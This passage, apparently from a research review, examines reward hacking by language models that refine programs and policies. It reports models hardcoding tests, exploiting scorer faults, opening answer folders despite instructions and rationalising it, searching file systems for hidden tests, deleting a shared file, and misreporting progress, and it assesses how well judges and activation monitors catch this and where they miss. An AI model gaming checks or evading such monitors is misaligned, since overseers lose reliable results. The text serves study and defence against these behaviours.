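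In Prism, a task in which the program assigns AI models to graphics processors, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the processors' memory limit. The program's check of the limit then raised an error, which the program caught before carrying on, so the limit no longer applied. In Cloudcast, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes. It rewrote the file so that some of the data was never sent, which cut the cost by 90%.

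Cheng and colleagues therefore advise starting with diffs and moving to full rewrites only if the search needs programs with a different structure. Before allowing full rewrites, a researcher should remove any code the model has no reason to change. Smaller edits also keep each program close to its parent, which makes the search steadier but can stop it from reaching a better design.

Their argument assumes that a diff cannot touch code outside the marked region. The missing slice at round 1,264 shows that the version of OpenEvolve that Poudel and colleagues used could apply a model's diff to code that was meant to be off limits. Poudel and colleagues propose about ten lines of code to reject such edits, a sentence in the prompt explaining the markers, and a scorer check for outputs that have the wrong length or keep everything.

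Of these, only the check in the scorer would have stopped all three cache exploits, because in the 500-round runs the model was allowed to edit the selection function. Another of Cheng and colleagues' cases also needed a fix in the scorer. A program had to spread the work of a model's "experts", the parts that handle different inputs, evenly across processors. One candidate balanced the load by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The fault was in the function the model was supposed to write, so the researchers changed the scorer to require at least one copy of each expert.

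Cheng and colleagues also suggest penalizing each line of code to discourage stored answers. This would count against a long table of cases, but it would not have affected the cache exploits, which removed five characters and no lines.

### Hardcoding tests and looking for answers

In software engineering, the scorer is often a test suite. Each unit test runs part of a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. Test hardcoding means writing the expected outputs into the program instead of a method that computes them:

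```python
def sort(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    return numbers
```

This function passes a test that uses the list 3, 1, 2 but fails on most others.

How often current models game tests depends heavily on the task. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two existing benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written specification, so a program can pass only by treating the tests as special cases. The models gamed 78–100% of these tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, they did so in at most 2% of cases. The ImpossibleBench figure therefore shows how models behave when no program that follows the specification can pass, not how often they hardcode tests in general. A model in a refinement loop may be in a similar position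 late in a run, when it is still being prompted for a higher score but has no legitimate improvements left to make.

Roth and colleagues' own benchmark measures a different behaviour, reading answers that someone has left lying around. They took 89 command-line tasks and added a folder to each that contained the reference solution and the tests, with software that logs every access. They then varied the instructions:

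| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files | Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid solving the task in an unintended way | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The figures from runs without any instruction are hard to interpret because the folder's description, as Roth and colleagues print it, explains what the files are for but does not forbid opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The runs with a warning are better evidence of gaming. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether copying the solution was an exploit and concluded that it was valid problem-solving. GLM-5.2, explicitly forbidden to read the folder's contents, ran the files and then argued that running them might be allowed.

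Under the general warning, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. But half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, so opening the folder was often not a last resort. The log records only this planted route, so the total rate of gaming could be higher.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers and tested whether models would still look for them. Nearly every model did, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's history for the later fix, then the version-control system's internal files, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. These searches could not raise a score because there was nothing to find, but they would succeed in a less carefully prepared environment.

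Many environments are not carefully prepared. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which researchers told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks without showing them the scorers' code. The models found exploits in 22% of the tasks, and in 53% of those from the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0. One task could be beaten with fake packages, fake processes or fake program files, so fixing one of these exploits would have left the others open. The audit measures how many tasks can be gamed, whereas Roth and colleagues and Gui measure what models do without being told to cheat.

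### The December 2026 figures

In December 2026, several outlets, including Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. The figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the test 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

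"Far less" here means less than other companies' models. The ranking doesn't show how much either company's models have improved, because it doesn't compare them with their predecessors on the same scenarios. The differences at the top are small. Five repeats of 25 scenarios make 125 runs, so 0.8% is one run and 4.1% is about five. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

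Gray Swan also counts behavior other than gaming tests. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The 0.8% is therefore not a rate of test hardcoding. It also does not conflict with the 78–100% on ImpossibleBench, where Roth and colleagues tested earlier models on tasks that had no honest solution.

### Habits from training and selection during use

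One possible source of these cases is training. If reinforcement learning rewards a language model for using leaked answers or special-casing tests, the model may learn to look for such shortcuts and keep doing so in new tasks. Gui argues that this explains the searches for hidden answers. This is plausible, but an experiment on finished models can't confirm how they learned to search. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

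The model's weights are frozen in a refinement loop, so an exploit exists only in the programs and the prompts that include them, and deleting these removes it. The cache search suggests that a model with no tendency to cheat can still make the single faulty edit that selection requires. A model with a strong tendency to cheat might write an exploit in the first round, before any selection.

To test whether exploits come from selection or from the model and its prompt, one could have the model write a few thousand programs without feedback and count the exploits. If exploits were rare in these programs but common in the archive of a search, selection would be responsible, and the scorer would need repair. If they were common even without feedback, the model's habits or the wording of the task would be the more likely cause. Repairing the scorer would still help, but the model would probably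 keep writing programs that exploit other gaps.

### From test suites to episodes

Skipping part of the job is the exploit that applies most directly to policies that play whole episodes. If a scorer measures a delivery robot by its average time per delivered parcel, the robot can score well by delivering the nearest parcel and stopping, just as the scheduler placed only three transactions. If a scorer averages only the episodes that finish without an error, a program can raise its average by crashing on hard maps. The designer can prevent both by counting undelivered parcels and giving crashed episodes the lowest score.

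The output tricks carry over less well to policy code, because a simulator usually accepts one action at a time from a short list. That leaves less room for odd outputs than a function that can return any kind of list. A Python program could still return an object that redefines equality so that it matches a legal action, but converting each action to a plain integer would prevent this.

Rates of test hardcoding are an even weaker guide to policy code, because a unit test contains the right answer, whereas an episode's return measures only how well a series of actions worked. To hardcode an episode, a model must first find a good series of actions, and randomness within the episode can still make that series fail. Whether a model can search for hidden answers depends on what it can access. The model in Gallego's loop for Gathering and Cleanup has no files to search, but the coding agents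 used by Weng and by Zhang and colleagues do. If someone left the held-out seeds on the same machine, those agents would be in much the same position as the ones Roth and colleagues tested.

A longer search also gives exploits more chances to appear. Gallego's ordinary runs, which showed no reward hacking, contained 72 revisions in total. The scheduling exploit came to dominate 3 runs out of 120, and those 120 runs contained 24,000 proposals in total. If exploits came to dominate a policy loop at the same rate per proposal, the chance of this happening within 72 revisions would be less than 1%.

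## Testing whether a policy program generalizes

The test for hardcoding, which reruns a frozen program under changed conditions, also shows how far the program generalizes. The usual changes, in rough order of severity, are:

| Change | Exposes | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Lucky selection, routes stored for particular episodes | Anything that all seeds share, such as a fixed map |
| New layouts or levels | Stored maps, reliance on fixed starting positions | Constants that suit one size or one version of the physics |
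| Larger instances | Tables and time limits that fit only small cases | Constants that suit one version of the physics |
| Changed dynamics | Constants tuned to one simulator, and exploits of any fault that the change repairs | Exploits of faults that the change leaves in place |
| New goals | Behaviour tied to one objective or to a loophole in its scorer | Simulator faults, and loopholes that the new scorer shares |

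Even testing on new seeds can be useful. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) uses GPT-4o to evolve programs that land a spacecraft. It keeps ten candidates for 20 generations and scores each on only ten landings. The winning program's average score is therefore probably too high, and a few hundred new landings would show by how much.

The effect of a new seed depends on the game. It may change nothing in an Atari game without sticky actions, while in the survival game Craftax it generates a new world. The order of severity is also only approximate. The Dynamic Obstacles programs that Zhang and colleagues tested worked on a board with four times the area but mostly failed on smaller boards with random starts.

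Testing on new layouts, sizes and goals is no better than testing on new seeds at detecting a program that exploits a fault present in every episode. For example, a program that deletes the walls in FourRooms would still succeed in new mazes and with the goal in a new place. In a maze a hundred cells wide, it would have an even larger advantage over programs that leave the walls in place.

### Baselines and appearances

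A good score should be compared with a baseline, just as a drop in score should be compared with a reference program, because some tests are easy to pass without using any information from the game.

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) tested generalization on 20 families of unpublished puzzle games. Each family has 6 to 12 levels, about half of them held out. A language model received a game's source code without the held-out levels and wrote a player, either as a Python program or by directly setting the weights of a small neural network. For comparison, Lehmann ran two blind strategies. One replayed the solution to the known level with the most similar opening screen, and the other repeated one action, or alternated between two, until the episode ended. They solved only 2.5% and 3.9% of held-out episodes on average, but up to 26% and 46% in individual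 families. A 50% success rate would therefore be weak evidence of generalization in some of these games.

Lehmann also tested new levels and new appearances separately. Each level has up to ten renderings, which can turn the board, redraw the objects and swap the colours without changing the rules. Networks trained to imitate a perfect solver succeeded in 92% of episodes on known levels in familiar renderings, but in only 13% when the same levels had new renderings. For networks whose weights GPT-6 Astra had written, success fell by about 1 percentage point with new renderings, but from 78% to 56% on new levels. Changing both at once would not have shown which change caused the failures.

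### Craftax: 25 versions on 2,048 new worlds

Gallego's Craftax study is one of the largest tests of a policy program on new worlds. The player has 100,000 actions to gather resources, make tools, fight and descend through nine floors. Coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly edited a C program with the aim of getting the player to the last floor. The program's input covers only the area around the player, so it has to build its own maps.

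After development, Gallego froze 25 versions of the program and ran them all on the same 2,048 new worlds. Nobody had used these worlds to choose a version, so the results are free of the winner's curse. The table gives the last version from each stage of development:

| Main feedback during the stage | Worlds in which the program reached the last floor |
|---|---|
| Results of whole episodes | 0.29% |
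| Pass rate for each floor | 10.45% |
| Replays from saved moments | 15.09% |
| Goals that span several floors | 30.18% |
| Further work on prediction models and modules | 50.49% |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. Because every world has a different map, stored routes and maps cannot explain this result. The program could still be exploiting the game engine, and the result does not show how it would perform under changed rules.

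The common worlds also provided a second check on the final improvement. In five late campaigns, the agents developed a candidate and Gallego tested it against the current program on worlds reserved for that campaign. Only one candidate passed, gaining 3.81 points on 1,024 worlds (95% interval 0.71 to 6.91). If none of the five candidates had been any better, there would still have been about a 12% chance that at least one had an interval entirely above zero. On the common worlds, however, the final program reached the last floor in 301 worlds where the previous version had failed, and failed in 207 where that version had succeeded, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

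### Edits that helped on the next floor and hurt later

If $E_k$ means reaching floor $k$, the chance of reaching the last floor is

$$\Pr(E_8) = \prod_{k=0}^{7} \Pr(E_{k+1} \mid E_k).$$

Raising one of these probabilities doesn't always help, because an edit that gets the player through one floor more often can leave it with less health, food or time for the rest. In Gallego's example, a routine that succeeds 90% of the time but then leaves a 20% chance of finishing has an overall value of 0.18, while one that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves a 50% chance has a value of 0.40.

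During development, edits that improved an intermediate result often failed to improve the final one. Among 15 candidate edits in one round, the effects on reaching the next target floor and on reaching the last floor had a rank correlation of −0.71. Three edits for floors 3 and 4 raised arrivals at floor 5 by about 8 points but did not clearly raise arrivals at the last floor. Another edit lowered arrivals at floor 3 by 1.85 points but raised arrivals at the last floor by 4.33. In later work, a planner that tracked supplies roughly halved the time the player spent without water, but it reduced arrivals at the last floor by 2.34 points because it led the player past water that enemies were guarding.

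These edits show the kind of reversal that Skalse and colleagues use to define a hackable proxy, although no agent was trying to cheat. Keeping every edit that helped on the next floor would have kept some that made the program worse overall. Gallego therefore restarted both versions from the same saved moments, ran each to the end of the episode and compared their final arrivals.

Reaching the last floor is only a proxy for winning, which requires defeating a boss there. One version with a better model of enemy attacks reached the last floor in 36.23% of the common worlds, up from 30.18% for the version it came from, but its win rate fell from 5.71% to 3.27%. After Gallego made winning the objective, further edits to the final program raised its win rate from 8.94% to 28.37%. The program still reached the last floor in the same 1,034 worlds, because the edits took effect only on that floor.

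### New goals

Giving a program a new goal can show how much of its skill is reusable. Failing at that goal would not make the program hardcoded if it was built only to reach the last floor. Gallego first split a later version of the program into a fixed part, which handles maps, navigation and crafting, and a set of rules for strategy. The split program chose the same action as the unsplit version at each of 15.6 million decisions.

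Coding agents then wrote what Gallego calls a goal compiler, a Python function that turns a list of goals into new rules. One list asks the player to reach floor 1, return to floor 0, collect six pieces of coal and keep at least two of them, and then reach floor 2. The compiler calls no language model when it receives a new list. Five separate searches each developed a compiler on 16 lists of two to four goals, with 8 more lists for choosing the best candidate. Gallego tested all five compilers on 48 new lists of up to eight goals, using 32 new worlds for each list:

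| Goals in the list | Rules from the compilers | Original rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 74.88% | 57.03% |
| 5–6 | 71.80% | 34.18% |
| 7–8 | 67.23% | 17.38% |
| All lists | 71.30% | 36.20% |

The original rules do not use the list, although in this comparison a filter stopped them from spending resources that the list required them to keep. They still completed more than half of the short lists, presumably because a player on its way down visits many of the right floors and gathers many of the right materials, so the short lists are a weak test. The long lists are a better test because they were longer than any used in development, and the compilers led by about 50 points on them. All five compilers had overall success rates between 70.70% and 72.07%, so the result does not depend on one lucky search.

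A separate monitor checked whether each goal was complete by reading the game's state, and it ignored any progress the program reported. This prevents the kind of misreporting that the Cloudcast scorer accepted. The test was still fairly narrow, because all the lists used the same small goal language, four materials and the top four floors, and ran in the same game engine.

### Keeping the test out of reach

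Each of these tests assumes that the agent never had the test material during development. In one control experiment, Gallego gave a coding agent the Craftax engine and no starting program. The prompt listed four ranges of evaluation seeds, with an instruction not to use them. This gave the agent the seeds it would need to practise on the test worlds, and Roth and colleagues found that models do not always obey such instructions. The agent's program never reached the last floor in the evaluation, so it hardly matters here whether the agent obeyed, but a high score would have been harder to trust.

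*EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) enforces the separation with a server. The agent edits its program in a workspace and can ask the server to run it for a total of 128 practice episodes. The server returns scores and full traces for these episodes and saves every submitted version. When the episodes run out, the server tests the saved versions on 16 validation cases, picks the one with the best average and runs it on 32 further cases for the final score. The agent sees nothing from either set. It also doesn't choose the final version or the score that the researchers report, so it can't stop after a lucky result and report that, as an agent in Gauntlet could.

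There is some evidence that constants tuned on visible episodes can also suit other episodes. On tasks where progress came mainly from adjusting a controller, 61% of GPT-5.5's 31 numbers-only edits set a new best score on the hidden validation cases, compared with 38% of its 48 structural edits. But with only 16 validation cases, an edit can set a new best score by luck, and for the other three models, only 21% to 38% of numerical edits set a new best score.

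The server keeps the hidden cases secret only if the agents cannot reach its files. It listens on a local address, and most of the agents could run shell commands without the usual permission checks. All 16 environments are also public, so a model may recall their rules or code from training.

If the model needs to read the source code, the test levels have to be removed from it. Lehmann replaced the data for these levels with placeholders, and the redacted simulator raises an error on any attempt to build one. On the known levels, the redacted simulator matched the original frame by frame for 525,000 steps. The models that wrote the players had no tools, so they could not look for the missing levels elsewhere.

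After automatic redaction, separate AI agents reviewed the code and found leaks or broken code in 18 of the 20 game families. Some files still contained a solver, and others included the complete code for building held-out levels. A game's move limit can also leak information. If the limit is the length of the shortest solution plus a stated allowance, subtracting the allowance gives that length. Lehmann fixed these problems before the main study began. Removing test data gives stronger protection than forbidding its use, but someone has to check that the removal worked.

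### Do programs generalize better than neural policies?

Long before language models refined policy programs, researchers argued that such programs generalize better. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present a method called LEAPS and test it on Karel, the family of grid games that includes DoorKey. They generated 50,000 random programs in a small language and trained a neural network to represent programs as points in a continuous space, where programs that behave similarly are close together. For each game, they then searched this space for the program with the highest return.

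The programs that Trivedi and colleagues found on a 12-by-12 staircase and an 8-by-8 maze also had perfect returns of 1.00 on 100-by-100 versions, where the neural policies scored between 0.00 and 0.04. Only part of this gap measures generalization. One neural policy took the whole grid as input and could not run on a larger one, so they retrained it from scratch on the large grids. Its score of 0.00 shows that it failed to learn the large games. Another neural policy received the same local information as the programs, but it had scored only 0.13 on the small staircase, so it had learned little there that could generalize. The clearest failure to generalize was in the maze, where this second policy fell from 1.00 to 0.04.

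Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, repeated the Karel comparison with a simpler network. It received the same local information as the programs, plus the agent's last action. The last action matters on the staircase because the agent's surroundings can look the same on the way up and on the way down. The table compares this network with the earlier LEAPS programs:

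| Game | LEAPS, small grid | LEAPS, 100 × 100 | Network, small grid | Network, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb a staircase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect from four corners | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect every marker | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The network did at least as well as the programs in every game, and both failed at collecting every marker on the large grid.

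In the racing simulator TORCS, earlier researchers had found that programs could finish laps on new tracks where neural policies crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs were safer because they drove more slowly. The neural policies had trained on the reward

$$\beta V_x\cos\theta - |V_x\sin\theta| - V_x|d|,$$

where $V_x$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 makes speed less valuable compared with staying on course. On the easier training track, the average lap time rose from 54 to 77 seconds, compared with 61 for the programs. Of the 13 networks that learned to finish this track, 10 could also finish one new track and 9 could finish another. On a harder training track, only four networks learned to finish, but all four generalized to both of its test tracks.

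These percentages exclude the networks that never learned their training track, which were 17 of 30 on the easier track and 11 of 15 on the harder one. The program search worked in all three of its runs. With the cautious reward, networks that learned the training track usually generalized, but training was unreliable.

The third comparison, Parking, is inconclusive. The agent has to drive out from between two parked cars, and the gap is narrower in the test than in training. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 training cases, and both solved all 100 test cases. Six of 15 networks solved every training case, but none solved every test case. But average success in the test was about the same, at 16% for programs and 18% for networks. Programs look better if the designer needs a policy that never fails, though two successful programs are weak evidence.

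### Two conditions, applied to code from a language model

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the same researchers' version for ICML 2026, argues that generalization outside the training conditions (out of distribution, or OOD) depends on two things. The representation must be able to express a policy that generalizes (expressivity), and the search must be able to find that policy (discoverability). In Karel, both programs and networks could express a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall". Training found such rules more easily once the network received less irrelevant information.

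Python easily meets the first condition in most games, provided the program observes enough, but it can express a table of stored routes just as easily as a general method. LEAPS, like Liu and colleagues' DoorKey programs, uses a restricted language that can hardly store a map. LEAPS programs probably generalized partly because of this restriction, which Python lacks.

Language models have an advantage on the second condition because they can recall a general algorithm and write it in one edit. Rajabpour and colleagues tested this on mazes with wide corridors, where following a wall often fails. A loop using a Qwen coding model produced a breadth-first search after 21 rounds on 20-by-20 mazes, and the program had a perfect return on 100-by-100 mazes. A neural policy with memory scored 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones. The experiment shows that a model can find a program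 that generalizes. However, the program could read the positions of the walls and the goal, while the network sensed only nearby cells, and Rajabpour and colleagues had found the same fault of unequal information in earlier comparisons.

Nothing in a refinement loop also favours the general program if a specialised one scores just as well in development. Stronger optimization may make generalization worse. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the TORCS programs would also have stopped generalizing if the search had found programs that were faster on the training tracks. Language models can search more effectively than those older methods, so their programs may be more likely to specialise, though nobody has tested this on TORCS.

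Lehmann's puzzle games offer the closest comparison for current models, because the same small network obtained its weights in several ways:

| Player | Success on held-out levels |
|---|---|
| Network trained on all levels, including the held-out ones | 90% |
| Network trained only on known levels, best method | 11% |
| Network with weights written by GPT-6 Astra | 56% |
| Python programs by the four strongest models | 97–100% |

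The 90% figure shows that the network could express good policies for the held-out levels, though it does not test generalization. Training on the known levels did not find those policies. GPT-6 Astra did much better with the same network, so the trained versions did not do worse because they were neural networks.

The language models had read the rules in the source code, while the training methods used only 15 to 30 starting positions per family and variations on them. The models' prompts also included a warning to expect unfamiliar levels and appearances. Lehmann therefore treats the result as a comparison of access to information. Even when trained to imitate the successful Python programs on the known levels, the network scored only 10% on the held-out ones, so it had not learned the programs' rules from examples of correct play.

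## Does readable code make gaming easier to spot?

Researchers often give readability as a reason to write policies as programs. Zhang and colleagues contrast the explicit rules in their programs with the opaque mappings of neural policies, and Gallego describes running a policy program as cheap and auditable. Applied to gaming, the argument has four premises:

1. A program's text fixes everything the policy does.
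2. Gaming therefore leaves a trace in the text.
3. A reader can recognise that trace.
4. Someone can read as much code as the refinement loop produces.

The argument that readable code makes gaming easier to spot is most convincing when the reader can consult the source code of the simulator and the scorer, and only has to point out suspicious passages rather than prove that they are gaming. An experimenter can then test those passages. The reader may be a person or a language model. The weights of a neural policy contain no passages that a reader could point out in this way.

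Gallego and Zhang et al. both explain how selected programs work. This shows that people can follow such code, but neither study measured how often a reader would notice gaming in it.

### Does the text fix the behaviour?

A program that uses no clock, outside data or unseeded random numbers always returns the same action for the same sequence of observations, and its text settles which action that is. But the effect of a line of code on the game also depends on the simulator. Here are two ways to calculate where an agent would be after one step:

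```python
spot = env.positions[agent_id]
spot = spot + step      # makes a new array

spot = env.positions[agent_id]
spot += step            # changes the simulator's own array
```

The second version moves the agent if the simulator keeps positions in a NumPy array, as Gallego's Cleanup simulator does. If the simulator kept them as tuples, which Python cannot change in place, neither version would move the agent. Someone who has only the policy program therefore can't tell whether `+=` is a harmless calculation or a write to the simulator.

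Some programs also contain very little that a person could usefully read. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, and in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments a coding agent had 10,000 recorded steps of it to work from. The agent wrote a policy that predicts actions by kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method. In its usual form, the method calculates

$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i),$$

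where $x$ is the current observation, $x_i$ a recorded one, $k$ a measure of how similar they are and $\alpha_i$ a fitted weight. The code takes a few lines, but the behaviour depends on up to 10,000 stored observations and their weights. The policy scored 41.0, about the same as the attempts it learned from. Reading its stored numbers would be no easier than reading the weights of a network.

### Gaming that leaves no trace

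Readers cannot tell from a program's code alone whether selection biased its score. Suppose two refinement loops produce identical files. The first loop writes the program in one attempt and then draws five seeds to score it. The second draws the five seeds first, writes fifty programs and keeps this one because it scored highest. The program's true average is the same in both cases, but only the first loop's score is an unbiased estimate of it.

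The second premise therefore fails for evaluation overfitting. The problem is how the loop arrived at the score, so the evidence is in the log, which can show how many candidates the loop tried, which seeds it used, and whether anyone scored the winner again. The same is true of the navigation program with fifty lucky tie-breaking rules.

Other kinds of gaming do leave a trace in the code, although the trace may be missing code. For example, the cache policies that discarded nothing differed from a working policy by five missing characters.

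### What a reader would see

How much a reader has to know besides the program varies with the kind of gaming:

| Kind of gaming | What the program shows | What else the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stored route | A long list of moves and little use of observations | Almost nothing |
| Table of layouts | Coordinates, or a branch for each map | Which maps the program should handle |
| Threshold fitted to five seeds | A number in a comparison | Where the number came from, or how it does on new seeds |
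| Write to the simulator | An assignment, possibly to a local variable | How the simulator stores its state |
| Use of a scorer fault | Output that may look normal | What the scorer checks |

The Montezuma's Revenge route is easy to spot in the code, because even a reader who has never seen the game can tell that the program plays a fixed list of moves. A program could store the same route in compressed form, but a long, unexplained string of characters would also attract attention.

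A table of layouts is nearly as easy to spot, but whether it is a fault depends on which layouts the policy is meant to handle. The map that PromptPO's model recalled for Point Maze was correct for the default maze. The StarCraft program that identifies the map by the length of the observation contains the test `size == 136`, which a comment in the published listing explains. Without the comment, a reader would need to know the observation lengths of the different maps to see that this line restricts the rule to one of them.

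Fitted thresholds are harder. The same program controls Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against Zealots, which have to come close to attack. Two of its lines are:

```python
kite = danger < 2.8 or (tick-last_shot < 4 and danger < 5.7)
return move(vx, vy - (.35 if tick < 25 else 0), True)
```

The first line makes a Stalker retreat when the nearest Zealot is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 units shortly after the Stalker has fired. This is a sensible tactic, and a reader can work out what each number does. But the code doesn't show whether 2.8 is a good distance in most battles or just happened to work in the development battles. The second line adds a small vertical push to the retreat during the first 25 steps. That may suit the map's starting formation, but a reader can't tell from the line alone.

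An edit's history can help a reader understand a number in the code. In BipedalWalker, Zhang and colleagues' coding agent saw the robot's body move ahead of its supporting foot until it fell. The agent then lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, so that the supporting knee would extend sooner at low speed and the robot could switch legs earlier. A reader of the final program sees only 0.22, but a reader who also has the earlier version and the trace of the fall can see why a lower threshold should help. Even then, the explanation doesn't show why 0.22 would be better than 0.20 or 0.25.

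A reader has to know how the scorer works to recognise that a program exploits a fault in it. An expert in NumPy might notice that a cache policy returned every token, but would probably assume this was a bug that lowered the score. Only the scorer's code shows that the bug raises it. Similarly, the text-game scorer gives 0.5 to any program that plays legally and loses. A program that makes legal but aimless moves looks like a weak player, and the reader needs the scoring formula to understand why the loop kept it.

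It therefore makes sense to read the scorer before any of the programs. It is usually shorter than the programs combined, it changes less often, and one fault in it can affect every candidate.

### How well judges find gaming in code

Most measurements come from programming tasks, which are scored by tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard contest problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also checked for edits to the test files and had language models judge each final program from its code and the problem statement. People then reviewed the cases that any of these methods flagged.

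The held-out tests were informative but imprecise. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Of these, seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics that solved only part of the problem, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, a heuristic from Anthropic's Claude Code also passed the held-out tests because they covered the problem poorly. The file check mostly caught Google's Gemini deleting the test script after its correct solution had passed.

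The language-model judges did better. On 308 submissions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 confirmed hacks and raised 3 false alarms, or about 1% of the honest submissions. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge did not see the tests, so code written to match the wrong answer could look like an honest mistake. The one false alarm on a clearly specified problem was a legitimate solution with an adjustable parameter. Policy programs contain many such parameters, so a judge that treats them as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

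These error rates come from few cases. People reviewed 27 problems, and Gabor and colleagues checked only some of the unflagged submissions and assumed the rest were honest, so the true number of misses could be higher. Their rates of hardcoding imply that only about four of the twelve hacks were on clearly specified problems. GPT-5 caught all of those, but a judge that misses half of such hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Gabor and colleagues also expect contest programs to be easier to judge than large projects. They cite the evaluation organisation METR, which found the same miss rate of 16.7% on more complex tasks but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

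### Reading the code or the model that writes it

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of evidence on a much larger set of 173,561 attempts at contest problems by the small language model Qwen3-8B. Its monitor, HackTrace, reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it generates each piece of code. Small classifiers turn these activations into a score for how likely the attempt is to be a shortcut. A combined version also uses simple features of the finished files.

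The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a gamed attempt above an honest attempt at the same problem, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Model can edit the tests | Tests are read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the old and new test files | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| The same, plus a search for the tests' inputs and outputs in the code | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B prompted to act as a judge | 0.672 | 0.995 |
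| HackTrace, best version using activations alone | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| HackTrace, activations and file features | 0.996 | 0.999 |

When the tests are read-only, the gaming has to be in the solution, usually as stored answers or special cases, so comparing the test files doesn't reveal it. Even a small model acting as a judge could nearly always pick out the gamed program, and the simple search for test values also worked well. A refinement loop could similarly search each new program for long sequences of moves or coordinates that match the development traces. This would find stored routes and layouts but not fitted thresholds.

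The activations and the finished files give partly different information, since combining them worked better than using either alone. But reading activations requires access to the model's weights, and many loops use commercial models that don't provide it.

The near-perfect figures measure agreement with a set of labels, most of which GPT-5.4 assigned after reading the files, the tests and the results, including results on hidden tests. A fixed rule labelled the other 36,661 attempts honest because they had failed without changing the tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of 107,035 earlier attempts, and one person, with help from a language model, agreed with the final labels on 97.0% of 305 attempts. The labels covered stored outputs, special cases, altered tests and bypassed evaluation, all of which leave evidence in the files. They did not cover constants fitted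 to a few examples.

Most of the attempts also came from prompts with an instruction to pass the tests "by any means necessary." When the tests were read-only, the prompt even allowed the model to print the expected answers. After Jiang and colleagues removed this permission, shortcuts fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9%. At a setting that gave 1% false alarms on the main test set, the activation-based and self-report detectors caught 70–87% of the 37 remaining shortcuts. When the model could edit the tests, removing the words "by any means necessary" made little difference, and the model still took a shortcut in 19.5% of attempts.

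### Subtler gaming in longer records

Detection results are much worse when the gaming is deliberately subtle. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic transcripts of coding sessions, averaging 26 turns. After three software engineers checked them, 268 transcripts with reward hacks and 249 without remained. The hacks came from 54 categories, and the models under test did not receive the list.

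The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time. The score is a macro F1, which averages a combined measure of misses and false alarms over the two classes. Coin flips would score about 50% on this set. When GPT-5.2 could compare transcripts in groups, it reached 63%. The models had more trouble with hacks recognisable only from the meaning of the task than with hacks visible in the form of the code, whereas people did well on both.

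These models date from January 2026, and newer ones may do better. The comparison with EvilGenie still suggests that a judge's success depends heavily on what it has to find. EvilGenie's judge had a list of common tricks and one short program to read, and most of the confirmed hacks were hardcoded answers. A fault in how a policy program treats the simulator or the scorer is more like the hacks that a judge can recognize only by understanding the task.

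### A reviewer inside the loop

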